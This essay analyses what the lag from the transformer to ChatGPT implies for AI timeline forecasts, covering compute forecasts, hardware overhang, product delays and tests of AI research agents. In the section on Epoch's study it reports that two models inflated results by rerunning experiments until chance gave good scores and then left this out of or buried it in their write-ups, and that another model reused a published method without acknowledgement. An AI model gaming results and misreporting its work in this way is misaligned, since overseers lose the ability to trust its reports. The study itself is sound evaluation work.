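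## What the answer implies for forecasts of transformative AI

A common argument for expecting transformative AI late is that breakthroughs take years to mature. Even the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did probably needs at least one more idea as important as the transformer. So even if somebody publishes that idea tomorrow, it should take about five years to matter much.

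The argument implies that a forecast should add the time until the key ideas are found to the time it then takes to build a system from them. People disagree widely about the first. Bob McGrew, once OpenAI's head of research, thinks the ideas have already been found. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he names transformers, large-scale training on text and reasoning as the three things that artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. If building AGI takes 65 months from then, as long as it took to get from the transformer paper to ChatGPT, it would arrive in February 2030. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that fundamental discoveries are still missing and could take many decades. Some of its evidence is out of date, because it describes only moderate improvement in models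 up to o3-mini, which came out in early 2025.

A commenter in *Any changes to your median timeline until AGI* used to expect a new approach to machine learning every 10 to 15 years, but the transformer arrived only about five years after the previous wave began. That is the time between two ideas. It doesn't show how long an idea takes to become useful, for which ChatGPT is the more relevant example. Its 65 months divide roughly like this:

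| Period | Months | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer paper to GPT-3 paper | 35 | Chips at first, then evidence that a huge text model was worth the money |
| GPT-3 paper to the end of GPT-3.5's training | 20 | Building a better base model |
| GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT | 10 | Decisions about the product |

These causes have different implications for the next idea, so forecasters can't simply add five years to the date of a breakthrough.

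### Forecasts built on computing power

If computing power was the binding constraint, the next important idea will become useful when builders can afford enough operations, and it hardly matters whether somebody publishes it five years earlier or five months earlier. Suppose the idea needs R operations, builders can afford C today, and C grows by a factor g each year. The wait is then

log(R/C) / log g years.

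An idea might need 1,000 times more computation than anyone can now afford. If a dollar buys 38% more computation each year, as Cottier and colleagues assume, cheaper chips alone would close that gap in 21 years. If spending also doubled every year, the gap would close in seven.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known forecast of this kind. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and used biology to set rough limits. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it does about 10²⁴ in the first 30 years of life. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution might have done 10⁴¹. Cotra put most of the weight on estimates between these two, based on how much training a network of about the brain's size would need. Cotra then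 projected chip prices, budgets and improvements in algorithms, and arrived at a median date of around 2050, revised to about 2040 two years later.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo asked what people could have built with the ideas they already had if all the computers of 2020 had suddenly become a trillion times faster. He sketched five projects, including a vastly larger GPT-3, an agent trained on a huge library of video games, and a simulation of evolution. Anyone who thinks one of these would probably have been transformative should also take seriously the chance that a much smaller increase in speed would be enough.

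Both methods assume that extra computation can replace missing knowledge. The same tradeoff between recipe and computation applies to ChatGPT, so Cotra and Kokotajlo ask the right question if computing power is the constraint. But the answers depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the necessary computation every two to three years, whereas Ho and colleagues later estimated about eight months for language models. The low end of Cotra's range has also been partly tested, since GPT-3.5 probably took more than 10²⁴ FLOP and did not transform the economy.

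A forecast based on computing power also has to predict how much laboratories will spend, as well as how chips will improve, and spending depends on whether laboratories believe larger training runs will be worth the money. In late 2017 the largest training run, AlphaGo Zero, had taken about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the computing power used in the largest runs had been doubling roughly every three and a half months. GPT-3.5 took about eight times as much as AlphaGo Zero, which is three doublings, so a forecaster who knew that figure would have expected such a model by the end of 2018. OpenAI finished it in early 2022 because the largest runs almost stopped growing for several years. Laboratories could have paid for bigger runs but had little reason to think they would be worth it.

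In defence of such forecasts, an error of three years is small for a question whose answers differ by decades. This forecast was also too early, so it would have given people more warning than they needed.

### Hardware without an idea to use it

If knowledge was the constraint, there may already be enough chips for a much more capable system that nobody has thought of yet. Forecasters call this a hardware overhang. The system could then be built very soon after someone has the idea, and forecasters could not predict its arrival from trends in computing power.

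An overhang also affects how quickly a system can spread once it has been built. The 1,024 V100s that could have trained a model of GPT-3's size in 95 days could then have written about three million replies a day. A laboratory that trained a system able to do skilled work could similarly run many copies of it on the machines it already had. Without an overhang, the system would spread only as fast as factories could make chips for it. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that, by Epoch AI's upper estimate, nearly 2 billion AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

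The best reply is that important knowledge often needs large experiments. An idea that takes as little compute to test as the transformer did could come at any time, but researchers can't get evidence about scale, such as GPT-3 provided, until the hardware is available. People who expect gradual progress can add that the transformer did not cause an obvious jump in the standard tests of text prediction. Scores had been improving since at least 2014 and continued to improve at about the same rate when the first transformers arrived.

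It is hard to know in advance which kind of knowledge is missing. The AI researcher Irpan (2024) describes two broad theories. In the first, larger models will be enough for AGI, and researchers will soon solve the engineering problems. In the second, scaling current methods will reach its limits, and further progress will require very different ideas. Irpan allows for both, giving a 10% chance of AGI by 2028, 25% by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070.

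If scaling stops working, the search for a replacement may not be slow. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten concluded from one of its posts that the big laboratories are mostly content to scale for now, but could all turn to research at once if scaling stopped producing gains. In 2012 a similar search would have involved far fewer people and much less money. More effort doesn't guarantee a discovery, though, and the laboratories might lose some of their money if the returns from scaling disappear.

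### When the product comes late

OpenAI had GPT-3.5 for about ten months before it released ChatGPT. To the extent that product decisions caused the lag, the release date reflects when OpenAI chose to show the system rather than when it could have built it. The next important capability might also exist inside a laboratory for months before the public sees it. The timing of its release could depend on reasons that have little to do with the technology, such as staff disagreeing about whether anybody will want it.

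This is a reason for forecasters to date a capability from the end of training rather than from the launch. Outsiders can sometimes do so. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that when the evaluation organisation METR studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models.

Those who expect long lags can reply that transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy, so forecasts have to include the time that release and adoption take. A model that can do an accountant's job changes little until firms trust it with their accounts. Adoption probably does add years in fields where mistakes are expensive or the work is physical. It adds much less delay in AI research, because a laboratory can use a model for that without selling it to anyone.

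### Universe

Some ideas come long before what they depend on. In December 2016, OpenAI launched Universe, a large collection of video games and web navigation tasks. An agent received the pixels on a screen and acted through a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped that training on all the tasks together would produce a general agent. In the interview where he said ChatGPT could have been built in 2018 or 2019, Schulman called Universe a deeply correct idea that came perhaps a decade too early. TeamDay quotes him as saying that the system was unwieldy and that the models did not generalise.

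Universe is good evidence for long lags because OpenAI believed in general agents enough to build a whole platform for them, and the agents still didn't work. Today's agents that operate a web browser start from a large language model already trained on text about shopping baskets and login pages. Nobody had such a model in 2016, before the transformer and the V100.

However, researchers spent much of that decade finding out what was missing. With hindsight, the Universe team would have put the games aside and trained a language model as soon as it could get the chips. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi similarly concludes from Universe and the many attempts to train agents on Atari games that people aimed at agents too soon, but that once the groundwork exists, capabilities tend to come quickly and with little extra work.

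The length of a lag depends on where one starts counting. For a general computer-using agent, it was about ten years from the idea, but much shorter from the arrival of the last ingredient, a good enough language model. A forecaster who hears about a promising new idea therefore needs to find out what else it depends on, and can't learn that from the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT.

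### Larger budgets and faster copying

People who expect short lags can point out that the next idea will arrive in a much richer field. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers now spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents alone. At that rate, one researcher would spend more than GPT-2's $43,000 training budget in two days. A team with a good idea today doesn't have to spend two years persuading someone to fund a large experiment. It also helps that the cost of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the cost of any earlier transformative technology did, according to Epoch AI findings reported by Stewart.

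After GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no large laboratory needs convincing that a rival's demonstration deserves attention. But OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long paper, while companies now keep most of their methods secret. When METR published its study of Anthropic, the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A rival may therefore learn quickly that something is possible but still need many months to work out how to do it.

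Big budgets also do little for an idea whose prerequisites don't exist. Spending ten times as much on more games would not have made Universe work in 2016.

### Whether AI agents can shorten the search

If missing knowledge causes most of the lag, AI systems that do research could shorten it. Epoch AI tested this directly in October 2026 by asking two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

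The human method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). When a language model learns to write code by reinforcement learning, it usually gets a single number per attempt, which shows whether the program worked but not which part was wrong. Running the program often produces an error message too. The new method shows the model this message, has it reassess its attempt, and then trains it to give the same probabilities without the message as with it. This closely resembles the context distillation that Askell and colleagues described in 2021, so the main idea had been public for about four years.

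OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to beat, but had no internet access. They had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching the gain from the human method. Judged generously, Sol's achieved 35% of that gain, but it made training much slower. After correcting for this and excluding improvements that broke the spirit of the task, Epoch put the figure at 15%, and even that seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

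Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Their working notes show they recognised that this would inflate the figures, but Sol's write-up left the repetitions out and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. This matters for the lag because a laboratory that can't trust a result has to check it before investing in it. Much of the delay before ChatGPT came from a lack of convincing evidence, and unreliable reports don't provide that evidence.

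While Epoch was finishing the work, the companies released two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Both showed signs of having memorised the human paper, so Epoch could no longer use them to test whether AI can invent such a method, only whether it can carry one out. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. So even builders with full hindsight need the skill to make a recipe work. This is also a reason to be cautious about Schulman's estimate, although a good human team would probably make better use of a recipe than these models did.

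Computing power was not the obstacle. If the chips were H100s running at only 10% of their peak speed, each model had about 10²¹ FLOP available, more than 25 times what Barnett counts for the experiments in the transformer paper.

Epoch's result comes from a single problem, chosen because a human team had already solved it. Many able researchers would also have failed if given the same chips and starting point. Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been very fast and that these models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have.

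Other tests of open-ended work have had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) covers 25 machine-learning problems for which agents had 12 hours to design and run their own experiments and choose their own measures of success. All five models fell short of the target. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

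Agents do much better when the goal is clear. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and 79% of checks on training runs. They still fail three quarters of the hard programming tasks involved in running models efficiently. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* separates deep contributions from shallow ones. Its example of a deep one is Muon, a training method people developed in 2024, which cut the time to train a small language model by 21%. An AI system made part of the protein-folding program AlphaFold run over 15% faster than the best human version, but experts thought its strategy was much like their own, only better executed.

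Better execution can speed up a whole laboratory, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that it already has. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But AI can't yet make very important contributions to the central parts of training on its own.

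The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, and readers can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed. Scores on well-specified tasks may also be a poor measure of the ability to find new ideas. Still, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

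If such help had been available from 2017 and had halved the 55 months before GPT-3.5 was ready, but left the ten months of product work unchanged, the lag would have been about 38 months instead of 65. METR's low and high figures give 52 and 28 months. These estimates probably overstate the time saved, because some of the 55 months went into waiting for chips or training large models, which agents can't speed up much. The evidence so far suggests that AI can shorten the work that follows an idea by a useful amount, but not that it can replace the people who have the idea.

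### One success, judged afterwards

ChatGPT is a single case, with a lag of 65 months. If a lag has the same chance of ending in each month it lasts, and nobody knows anything else about the average length, the 90% range for the next lag is about three months to a century. Only knowledge of the causes can narrow this range, and the causes may be different next time.

Even the 65-month figure depends on choosing the transformer as the breakthrough. Counting from GPT-1 gives 53 months, and counting from the LSTM of 1997 gives 25 years. All three starting points are defensible, because ChatGPT needed a large text predictor, and both the transformer and GPT-1 built on decades of work on neural networks.

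ChatGPT is also famous because it worked, whereas ideas that never lead to a product have no lag to measure and are left out of the average. Schulman thinks it may be normal for a research project to end up off the main path of progress, and Universe would have looked like such a project for most of the past decade. A fair sample would include ideas from 2017 that still haven't led to a product, and their lags are already longer than ChatGPT's.

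Hindsight also makes it too easy to say when the lag began. In June 2017 the transformer was a better way to translate between languages, and few readers of the paper could have known that it would matter more than that year's other ideas. Something published in 2023 or 2024 may also matter more than its readers could have known. If so, part of the lag before transformative AI has already passed.
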